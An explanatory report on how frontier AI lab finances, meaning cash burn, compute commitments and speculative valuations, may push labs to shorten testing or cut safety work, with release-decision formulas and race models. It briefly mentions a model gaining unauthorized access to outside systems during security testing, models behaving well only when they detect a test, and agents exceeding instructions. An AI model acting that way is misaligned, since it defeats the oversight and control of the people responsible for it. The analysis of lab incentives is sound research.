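# Short-term revenue versus speculative valuation as drivers of frontier lab risk-taking

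## How are frontier AI labs paid for, and what risks can they take?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are very expensive to run because training the models and running them for customers takes huge amounts of computing power ("compute"). Each lab also has to decide how long to test a model before releasing it and how much to spend on making it safe. Testing takes time, and safety research uses staff and compute that could otherwise go into the next model.

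Money could make those decisions worse in two ways. A lab might hurry because it needs revenue soon, or because investors have bet enormous sums on its future dominance and it wants to keep them believing. A lab with plenty of cash should slow down if it was hurrying to pay its bills, but it may not if it was hurrying to sustain its share price.

### Reading a lab's accounts

Take an imaginary lab with the following year behind it.

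| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Operating expenses (including 1 of staff pay in shares) | 12 |
| Operating loss | 2 |
| Paper charge on convertible notes | 5 |
| Net loss | 7 |
| Servers bought at the end of the year | 4 |
| Cash burn | 5 |
| Cash in the bank at the end of the year | 15 |

Revenue is what the lab earns from customers. Operating expenses are the costs of running the business, such as salaries and rented compute. The operating loss is the $2 billion by which these expenses exceed revenue. Net loss also includes all other items, such as interest, taxes and changes in the paper value of what the company owes. This lab once borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. When the share price rises, the lender's claim grows, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash.

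Cash burn is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in, before any new funding. Of the lab's $12 billion in operating expenses, $1 billion was pay in shares, so it spent $11 billion in cash. It also paid $4 billion upfront for servers, though it will spread that cost over later years in its accounts. The lab therefore spent $15 billion in cash and took in $10 billion, a burn of $5 billion for the year. At that rate, its $15 billion in the bank would last three years, a period known as its runway.

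A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. Suppose the lab has promised $8 billion a year for five years, starting next year, on top of its present spending. The figures in the table stay the same, but if revenue doesn't grow, the lab will burn $13 billion next year, and its actual runway is about fourteen months.

The last quantity is valuation (V), the total worth of a company implied by the price investors pay for its shares. An investor who pays $3 billion for 2% of the lab values the whole at $150 billion. The lab receives only the $3 billion, which covers nearly three more months at the higher burn. At a valuation of $30 billion, the existing owners would have had to give up 10% of the company for the same cash. A high valuation therefore lets a lab raise money while its owners give up less of the company.

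Anthropic's real figures show how much these measures can differ. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss was about forty times larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of that came from the rising value of its convertible notes, which means the net loss was large mainly because the company had become more valuable. Half-year figures are available from its S-1, the filing that a US company makes before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but most of this was not cash leaving the company, since its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same period, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Cash from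 operations leaves out purchases of servers and buildings, so a company can have a positive figure and still burn cash overall.

The commitments are real obligations, however. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). One reason to sign multi-year contracts is that they make compute cheaper. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term deals, which costs it significantly more.

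### Who pays

Google and Meta can pay for their AI models from their "massive businesses in search and social media" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A lab with such a parent can survive a year in which its models earn little. But even a very rich parent looks for outside funds. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). xAI is a mixed case because its parent, the rocket company SpaceX, raised $75 billion from the public in its own IPO in June 2026.

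OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and depend on customers and outside investors for money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock, so Google, which has its own frontier lab, is helping to fund a rival.

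OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The full round was to be $20 billion, but on 2 December *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had extended the round and that part of it was still open.

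Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is funded entirely by investors. Ilya Sutskever founded it after leaving his post as chief scientist of OpenAI. In July 2026 it had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia had just bought a stake of undisclosed size, and SSI said the money would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year. By late August it had raised $7 billion and might have been close to unveiling a first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It is hard to say whether SSI is at the frontier, because it has no model for outsiders to test. It belongs on the list because it is the clearest example of a lab that investors fund purely for what it might become.

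Until June 2026, the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Liang Wenfeng founded both companies, and DeepSeek had been the standard example of a lab funded by its owner's other business. Its first outside round then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including some 20 billion from Liang himself. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites one source as saying that Liang told investors the company cared only about making its models more intelligent.

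By November, DeepSeek's backers included Tencent and China Mobile. Their joint investment vehicle held 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek was worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), up from about 400 billion yuan in June. Within half a year, it has moved from relying on one owner's money to a position more like OpenAI's, and its new investors will presumably want a return.

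### Why a valuation can be called speculative

Anthropic's listing price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. To see how much of that the existing business can account for, multiply its yearly revenue by a profit margin, and the resulting profit by the number of years' profit a buyer might pay for a mature company:

value of present business = revenue × margin × multiple

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year. If it keeps 11% of that as profit, it earns about $7.5 billion a year. At 20 times annual profit, the business would be worth about $150 billion, a tenth of its $1.5 trillion price. The other $1.35 trillion depends on expected growth.

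Both assumptions are debatable. The 11% margin is close to the roughly 10% that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, but that "adjusted" figure excludes pay in shares and some charitable contributions. With those included, the company made an operating loss, so the present business would have no value by this method. A more generous calculation, using the third quarter's adjusted margin of 15% and doubling the multiple to 40, gives $408 billion, which is still only 27% of the price. SSI has no revenue, so its entire $32 billion valuation reflects expectations about the future, whatever margin is assumed.

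"Speculative" here means based on expectations about the future, not mistaken. At the same 11% profit margin and 20 times earnings, Anthropic would need about $680 billion of yearly revenue to justify its listing price, ten times what it had. Tenfold growth would be implausible for most companies, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in the preceding year. Its quarterly growth was slowing, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If growth somehow stayed at 47% a quarter, revenue would rise tenfold in a year and a half. At 20% a quarter, that would take a little over three years.

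Investors disagreed about the odds. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". He pointed to unknowns such as the size of the market and the strength of "moats", the barriers that stop rivals from taking a company's customers. Other investors pushed the shares to just over $97 by the end of the first day, 17% above the listing price. The price is speculative whichever side proves right.

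### Three forms of risk-taking

A lab takes risks when it releases a model or uses it internally after less testing, spends less on safety, or raises its models' capabilities faster than its safeguards improve. "Less" means less than the same lab would have done without the financial pressure. Nobody can directly observe what the lab would have done, which is a large part of why the subject is hard to study.

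A lab can take more risk in one of these forms without taking more in the others. It may test each new model for months and still cut the team that studies the dangers of the next one. It may withhold a model from customers while using it to write code and run experiments. A model kept in-house can still be dangerous. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that its model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing.

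Safe Superintelligence (SSI) shows the separation most clearly. In July 2026 it had nothing on sale, so it could not have been rushing products to market, yet it was preparing to increase its compute tenfold to raise capabilities quickly. This plan does not show that safeguards will fall behind. Sutskever and his cofounders put safety in the company's name, but outsiders have little evidence to check that promise.

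A lab's safety budget can also mislead. If a lab triples its safety spending while its capabilities spending grows tenfold, its safeguards may still fall behind its models' capabilities. Someone who looked only at release dates, or only at the safety budget, could easily call a lab cautious when it was taking more risk elsewhere.

### The two explanations

According to the cash explanation, a lab's near-term need for revenue determines how quickly it releases models and how much it spends on safety. The lab has to pay for salaries and compute contracts with limited cash, and a finished model earns nothing from customers during testing, so managers shorten the tests. Safety research that won't bring in revenue this year is also an obvious thing to cut. The pressure should be strongest at a lab with little cash left and large commitments coming due, and weak at one whose parent company can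 cover its losses.

The valuation explanation holds that investors' bets on a lab's future dominance, and the lab's wish to sustain them, determine how fast it releases models and how much it spends on safety. If nine-tenths of a company's price rests on growth, looking like a follower threatens most of what its owners hold. The lab then has a reason to release early and to put its money into capabilities even when it has plenty of cash. This can happen without investors giving orders. Anthropic's cofounders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but they also own shares and may want to sell more of them. It is fairly clear that investors pay for something beyond foreseeable revenue. In a newsletter written when SSI was in talks to raise money at a $30 billion valuation, The Information asked why funding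 kept flowing to model makers with no product, and concluded that investors must be weighing more than revenue projections. It is much less clear that this changes how a lab tests its models. Revenue and valuation pressures also reinforce each other, since fast-growing revenue supports a high valuation and a high valuation makes it cheaper to raise cash, so a single hurried release can serve both.

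## How could a shortage of cash make a lab less careful?

The faster a lab burns cash, the sooner it runs out. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Sales were not making up the difference. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed near $50 billion for two months up to the end of November, almost 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

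A company that is short of cash can sell shares, borrow, cut spending or bring in revenue sooner. If investors and lenders hesitate, it has to cut spending or rush its products to market, and safety can suffer either way.

### What an extra dollar is worth

The value of cash (λ) is what one extra dollar now is worth to the company. It is 1 when the company has plenty of money and higher when money is short, because the extra dollar then helps the company avoid a setback, such as dropping a good project or closing down.

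Bolton, Chen and Wang calculate how this value, λ, changes as a company's cash runs down in *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management*. Their model company pays a 6% fee on money it raises by selling new shares, plus a fixed cost equal to 1% of its capital. λ is 1 when the company has ample cash and about 1.7 when the cash runs out and it has to sell shares. If the company can't sell shares and must close when its cash is gone, λ climbs to 30, because an extra dollar may help save the business.

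A company should fund a project only if each dollar spent brings in at least λ dollars of later value. Suppose a safety project would save a lab $1.50 in future losses for every dollar it costs. The lab funds the project if λ is 1 and drops it if λ is 1.7.

But the lab would also drop a capability project with the same return. In the version of the model where the company must close, it sells off its equipment at a rate of more than 60% a year as its cash nears zero. A cash shortage by itself therefore makes a lab smaller and slower, including at training new AI models. It makes the lab less careful only if the lab cuts safety more than its other work.

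There are two reasons to expect that. First, a product feature that attracts customers this quarter brings in cash while cash is scarce, so every dollar it earns is worth λ dollars. Research on controlling the next generation of models may bring in money only years later, when the lab hopes λ will be back to 1. Second, much of the benefit of safety research goes to others, since a lab that pays for a discovery about safe training can't easily stop its rivals from using it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists high upfront costs and large spillovers among the reasons AI companies spend too little on safety research.

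A lab short of cash may also be reluctant to move compute from customers to safety research, because it would lose revenue. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides a fixed stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research during a period of very rapid progress. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts. A lab that can't afford to lose the early revenue could take the compute from capability research instead, but this would delay its next model.

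### A rule for early release

Imagine a lab that has finished a model and can either release it now or test it for another d months. Releasing now brings in R dollars of revenue a month during that time. It also adds a probability p of an accident that ruins the company, which would lose its whole value V. On these terms, the lab releases early if

λRd > pV

Take R = $1 billion, d = 2 months, p = 1% and V = $1,250 billion. The gain from releasing early is $2 billion times λ, and the expected loss is 1% of $1,250 billion, or $12.5 billion. The lab releases early only if λ is above 6.25.

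V matches OpenAI's valuation in its latest funding round. OpenAI's $50 billion of annualized revenue is about $4.2 billion a month, so a single model earning $1 billion a month would account for about a quarter of its sales. The 1% is an assumption, because nobody knows how much risk two months of testing would remove. The answer depends heavily on that figure, as the table shows with R, d and V held fixed.

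| The lab's situation | λ | Releases early if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of cash | 1 | 0.16% |
| Can raise money at a cost of 4% | 1.04 | 0.17% |
| Out of cash but able to sell shares | 1.7 | 0.27% |
| Break-even point in the example | 6.25 | 1% |
| Out of cash and about to close | 30 | 4.8% |

If the added risk, p, is 0.1%, even a rich lab releases early, but at 1% only a desperate one does. A lab that must raise cash through an expensive share sale decides differently from a rich lab only when p is in the narrow band between 0.16% and 0.27%.

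High values of λ also seem to be rare. Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, estimate an average of about 1.02 from company data. They reason that a company already raising money can't value an extra dollar at more than it costs to raise one, which most estimates put at around $1.04. They consider earlier estimates as high as 1.77 implausible for an average company. In the simulations by Bolton and colleagues, λ also stays close to 1 most of the time, because the company saves cash and trims investment well before an emergency.

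OpenAI's fundraising allows a rough check. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that the company sought $30 billion in September at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, and later cut the target to $20 billion. If its owners thought the company was worth $1.4 trillion, selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would mean giving up about $1.12 of value for each dollar raised. To reach a λ of 6.25, they would have to be willing to sell shares for 16% of what they thought the shares were worth.

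A lab with a high V is unlikely to have a high λ as well. A lab that investors value at $1,250 billion can get the $2 billion by selling 0.16% of itself. That costs its owners as much as a 0.16% chance of losing the whole company, which is why the first row of the table shows the same number. As long as investors will buy at that price, the owners have no financial reason to accept a larger added risk to get the cash.

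The cash explanation therefore requires that investors won't buy, or won't buy in time. That could happen, since OpenAI's round was still partly open in early December. Borrowing also has limits. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, shows that beyond some point a company can't get more credit by offering a higher interest rate, because the added debt lowers the company's value. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the frontier labs as "commercially fragile" because they depend so heavily on continued market confidence. If the market lost that confidence, λ would rise and V would fall at the same time. At a V of $300 billion, the break-even λ in the example drops from 6.25 to 1.5, so a lab with a λ of 1.7 would release early. If V fell below $200 billion, even a lab with plenty of cash would release early.

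The example probably overstates how much the lab gains by rushing. The lab has to pay for the compute that serves the new model's customers, and some of them would otherwise have kept paying for its older model. If only half of R is extra cash, the break-even λ doubles to 12.5. The rule also leaves out any valuation the lab might lose by releasing late, which is central to the valuation explanation.

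### Losses that fall on other people

The company can lose at most V. Suppose the accident would ruin the lab and also do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. At a probability of 1%, the total expected loss is $62.5 billion, and early release would be worthwhile only if λ were above 31. But the lab counts only its own expected loss of $12.5 billion, so it still releases early at any λ above 6.25.

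Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay for the harm that a court holds it responsible for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes how this affects the care people take. Once a lawsuit would take everything a company has, an accident twice as bad would cost it no more, so it has no financial reason to take extra care, though its managers may still care about the people it could harm.

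This problem exists at a rich lab too. A shortage of cash makes it worse to the extent that the company's value also falls, since a less valuable company has less to lose in court. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in AI insurance, adds that competition gives companies more reason to prevent harm to their customers than harm to bystanders. Rival labs are also bystanders, because a disaster at one lab could damage the whole industry's reputation, and the lab that caused it would bear only part of that damage.

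### What debt adds

Debt can lead the owners of a struggling company to take chances they would otherwise refuse. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake.

Suppose a lab owes $100 billion. If it tests its next model fully, the company will certainly be worth $110 billion, of which the creditors get $100 billion and the owners $10 billion. If it rushes, it has an even chance of ending up worth $180 billion or $40 billion. The average is still $110 billion, but the owners get $80 billion half the time and nothing the other half, which averages $40 billion, while the creditors' average falls from $100 billion to $70 billion. Rushing therefore gains the owners an average of $30 billion at the creditors' expense, which economists call risk-shifting.

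The owners would gain even if rushing destroyed value overall. If the bad outcome left only $10 billion, the company's average value would fall to $95 billion, but the owners would still get $40 billion on average. Limited liability makes this possible, because creditors can't pursue shareholders for what the company fails to pay. Lenders understand this danger, and Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000.

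Risk-shifting is weak when a company is worth far more than it owes, because the owners then bear most of any loss themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic look closer to this case at their late-2026 valuations. Compute commitments resemble debt, though, because the lab has promised to pay fixed sums whatever happens to its sales. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, about 60% of its listing price. But Anthropic will get computing capacity for that money, unlike a borrower repaying an old loan. The commitments would affect it like debt mainly if the capacity turned out to be worth much less than the agreed price.

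Bolton and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. In their model, a company that runs short of cash becomes more averse to risk, because a bad stretch could force it to close or raise money expensively. That company still has a valuable future to protect, whereas risk-shifting appeals to owners whose shares are nearly worthless. A lab with good prospects and a temporary funding gap should therefore avoid desperate gambles. It may still shorten its tests, though, because holding back a model would certainly lose revenue, while an accident is only possible.

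Debt can also stop a company from making worthwhile investments, a problem known as debt overhang. Suppose a $1 billion safety program would add $1.5 billion to the value of a struggling lab, and the lab has $0.8 billion of debt that it couldn't otherwise repay. If the owners pay for the program, the first $0.8 billion of the benefit goes to the creditors, and the owners get back only $0.7 billion of their $1 billion. They therefore refuse, even though the program would create a net $0.5 billion of value. In Myers's simple case, owners invest only if a project is worth more than its cost and the promised debt payment combined.

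He applies the argument to all optional spending, including maintenance, research and staff training. Safety work seems to belong on that list, but so does capability research, so an overhang would slow a lab down as well as make it less safe. The problem is greatest for companies whose value lies in future growth, because that value depends on spending they haven't yet done. Future growth made up about nine-tenths of Anthropic's listing price on the earlier estimate, which is a good reason for a lab to rely more on shares than on loans.

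Lenders can't easily solve the problem by contract. They would have to prove that a project was worth more than it cost, and they would depend on the managers' own estimates. Managers who didn't want to spend the money could give pessimistic ones. Myers concludes that the only enforceable promise is to set the money aside in advance. A lab's promise to spend "enough" on safety would also be hard to enforce, since outsiders can hardly check what is enough.

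### Safety that customers can see

Concern for its reputation normally discourages a company from cutting corners. Customers who can't judge a product before buying it rely on the seller's record, so a seller that cheats saves money today but loses sales later. A company that may fail before then has less reason to worry about losing those sales. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, show that debt can make a company's promise of high quality less believable and so reduce its value.

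A hurried release can work the same way. Suppose it brings in two extra months of revenue, $2 billion, but disappoints customers enough to cost the lab 10% of its revenue for the next twenty months. The later loss is also $2 billion, so a lab with plenty of cash gains nothing by hurrying. But if the lab is short of cash, with λ at 1.7 now and 1 later, the early $2 billion is worth $3.4 billion to it, and it releases despite the harm to its reputation.

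Maksimovic and Titman also find that debt can have the opposite effect if a company's assets would sell for a lot in liquidation. An owner without debts could sell shoddy goods, close the business and keep the proceeds from its assets. In an indebted company, creditors would take those proceeds first, so the owner has more reason to protect the company's reputation. A lab that rents most of its compute has little equipment to sell, so the first result probably fits it better. Accident records in other industries can help show whether distressed companies become less safe.

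The main objection to the cash explanation also rests on reputation. Business customers pay for reliability, so a lab that badly needs revenue may have to spend more on safety to get it. A bank, for example, won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent might leak or delete them. Landymore reports that OpenAI now earns most of its money from business customers, and that Anthropic overtook it by winning that market.

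Customers can react quickly to a disappointing model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Matt Shumer, an investor who had tested it early, called it almost unusable for really complex tasks, and people familiar with the company's finances blamed the model's cool reception for much of the weak growth, according to Huxiu. Revenue had already stopped growing before the release, so GPT-6.2 can explain only part of the weakness. The complaints were more about usefulness than safety, though the two are hard to separate for a customer whose agent wrecks a database.

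The objection is convincing for the kinds of safety that customers can observe. They notice wrong answers, leaked documents and agents that exceed their instructions, and can take their business elsewhere. They can't easily find out whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, or what it does inside the lab before its release. And if a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on strangers, it may still work well for everyone who pays for it. A need for revenue gives a lab little reason to spend money on reducing these dangers, unless outside testers or regulators make the results visible to buyers.

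A lab short of cash could therefore increase its total safety budget and still cut the part that protects outsiders. Some safety measures even drive customers away. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some from legitimate researchers, and extra checks on an agent's actions make it slower and more expensive. These measures reduce revenue immediately, so they are the hardest to keep when λ is high.

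## How could investors' bets on dominance make a lab less careful?

A lab that releases late can lose more than a few months of revenue. Investors who paid for a future leader may decide that they own part of a follower, and the valuation falls. The cost of delay (g) is the share of its valuation that a lab expects to lose this way. With this cost in the release rule, a lab releases early if

λRd + gV > pV

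In the earlier example, the lab could gain $2 billion of revenue by skipping two months of tests, at a 1% risk to its $1,250 billion valuation. If g is also 1%, waiting costs the lab an expected $12.5 billion of valuation, the same as the expected loss from skipping the tests. The two losses cancel, so any extra revenue favours early release. A lab with plenty of cash would release early once g passes 0.84%, and more cash wouldn't make it wait.

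### When a high valuation makes a lab careful

Moving gV to the other side gives λRd > (p − g)V, so the effect of a higher valuation depends on whether p or g is larger. The table shows what a lab with plenty of cash gains by releasing early when p is 1%.

| Cost of delay (g) | Gain at V = $1,250 billion | Gain at V = $2,500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$4.25 billion | −$10.5 billion |
| 0.9% | $0.75 billion | −$0.5 billion |
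| 1% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1.1% | $3.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2% | $14.5 billion | $27 billion |

When g is 0.9%, doubling the valuation turns the small gain from releasing early into a small loss, so the lab finishes its tests. When g is 1.1%, the lab releases early at either valuation, but it is harder to deter at the higher one. A $4 billion fine for skipping tests would deter a lab worth $1,250 billion but not one worth $2,500 billion.

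A company's franchise value is the future profits it would lose by failing. Michael Keeley applied the idea to American banks in 1990. Regulation had made bank charters valuable by limiting competition, and he argued that banks took more risk once new competition eroded that value. A bank loses little of its charter's value by turning down a risky loan. A lab's valuation is a less reliable reason to be careful, because most of it rests on growth that a rival could take.

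The rule also assumes that an accident destroys the whole company, which few accidents do. If an accident would cost the lab a fifth of its valuation, a 1% risk of it is an expected loss of only $2.5 billion, which a g of 0.2% is enough to offset. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion even after it disclosed that a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. For accidents of that size, a high valuation gives a lab little reason to be careful.

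### What being late might cost

If most of the prize goes to the leader, g is large. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

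In a model by Armstrong and his coauthors, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins the race and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. They call e "enmity". For a company, e can stand for the share of its value it loses when a rival wins. If a lab's valuation depends on dominance, e is close to 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The cut also adds a disaster risk of x in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, n being the number of teams. Teams keep cutting until gain and loss are equal, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

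s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, the teams choose full safety. A large μ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, so teams gain little by taking risks. The next table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
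| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, a bigger penalty for losing, and more information all raise the risk in this model. Its percentages depend on an artificial scale and aren't forecasts. Doubling every payoff would leave each team's choice unchanged, so a higher valuation makes the race riskier only if a larger share of it depends on being first.

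*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs in which the winner gets half of the industry's future value and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Arriving a month later lowers a lab's expected value by about 2.75%, of which 2.5 points come from worse odds of winning and 0.25 points from receiving its profits later. If all three labs slowed down together by a month, they would lose only the 0.25%, since their odds of winning would not change.

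In this model, the racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint value, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Revenue from customers doesn't affect the labs' choices, so a prize can drive a reckless race even when the labs aren't short of cash. Gan chose the 2.75% value of g, the effect of a head start, to make the labs put half of their compute into capability research, the pace that the scenario assumes, and did not measure it.

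Labs race partly for the prize and partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Imagine three labs worth $1,250 billion each, with g and p both at 1%, where an accident at any of them would ruin all three. Each lab gains $2 billion by releasing early, whatever the others do. If all three release early, none gets ahead, and each faces about a 3% risk of ruin, an expected loss of roughly $37 billion.

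*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes an extreme case of this logic, in which a disaster would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it. The harm is the same for the first mover and the second, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to move first, and even the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't slow anyone down. This result depends on a race in which the loser gets almost nothing and each player assumes that its rival will press ahead.

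In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when enough firms compete, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

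Races seem easier to stop when firms can see and respond to each other's moves. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm keeps going as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. This is very close to comparing g with p. Beyond that point, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each would see the other stop immediately, neither goes further. If they would find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes.

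Their later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again. Firms can only end up racing when risk is low and holding back when it is high, but they could do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest capabilities, so knowing what rivals can do helps here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it does harm. This is because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Labs release AI systems repeatedly and watch their rivals closely, so the newer models probably describe them better.

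The models also differ on whether one lab's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to go slowly leads rivals to slow down too. With Gan's baseline numbers, a small slowdown by one lab leaves its rivals' pace unchanged.

All of this assumes that being first is very valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list reasons why the loss could last. Early users supply data that improves the model, switching becomes harder once an AI agent has adapted to a customer's habits, and a lab with better models can use them to build the next one faster.

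However, an article in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant, and that rivals quickly copy what a leader learns. The cost of delay can even be negative. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm may hold back so that a rival's release shows whether the technology is safe. This happens when tests before release are unreliable and the firms' systems are similar enough for one to reveal the other's faults. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long for someone else to go first. Nobody has measured g for a frontier lab, and these arguments are consistent with anything from below zero to several percent.

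### Managing for the share price

Managers may hurry even when it is bad for the company, because a delay can lower the share price at once, while an accident may come after they have sold their shares. Suppose a lab's managers will sell a fifth of their shares before any accident could happen. On those shares, they bear the cost of delay but none of the accident risk. Leaving revenue aside, they gain from hurrying once g exceeds 0.8%, but the company gains only once g exceeds 1%.

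This works only if buyers don't know that the lab skipped its tests, since they would otherwise pay less for the shares. But buyers don't have to be naive. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, and outsiders can't see them do it. If investors require a 10% return and treat half of any earnings surprise as permanent, an extra dollar of earnings raises the company's value by $5. Managers who are about to sell a tenth of their shares will then sacrifice up to $1.83 of next year's earnings for that dollar, compared with $1.10 if they planned to keep all their shares.

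Investors in this model expect the padding and subtract it from what the company reports. Managers still pad the figures, because investors would subtract just as much from an honest company's figures and undervalue its shares.

The argument applies to spending that outsiders can't easily separate from ordinary costs. Investors can see a new data center, but they can hardly tell how many weeks a safety team spent on a model. Stein adds that the pressure is greater at a company that must sell new shares to pay for its investments. A lab that spends more than it earns is therefore under more of this pressure, even if it never comes close to running out of money.

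The same model predicts less pressure on start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of young technology companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But investors in AI watch other numbers. At a conference held by The Information, Martin Fichtner of the Singaporean investment fund Temasek said he watches whether the growth in demand keeps accelerating. He said even a slight flattening would make people nervous.

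*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) shows that managers have a reason to deliver growth when investors watch it. Suppose a day's work adds $90 to profit if a manager spends it on increasing sales and $100 if she spends it on cutting costs. Investors believe the company is pursuing growth, so they add 60 cents to its value for each unexpected dollar from sales but only 20 cents for each unexpected dollar from lower costs. A manager who will soon sell half her shares counts $90 plus $27 for the day spent on sales, and $100 plus $10 for the day spent on costs. She chooses growth, which confirms what investors believed. If they had expected cost-cutting and reversed the two amounts, she would have cut costs.

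A company can keep focusing on growth long after it has stopped being the best strategy, and then change course too abruptly. Aghion and Stein give the example of Amazon, which, according to its founder, spent four years focused only on growth and then almost two years focused almost entirely on lowering costs. Like cost-cutting, safety work competes with growth for staff and time, but its results are harder for investors to see. A lab whose valuation depends on growth could neglect safety work for the same reason.

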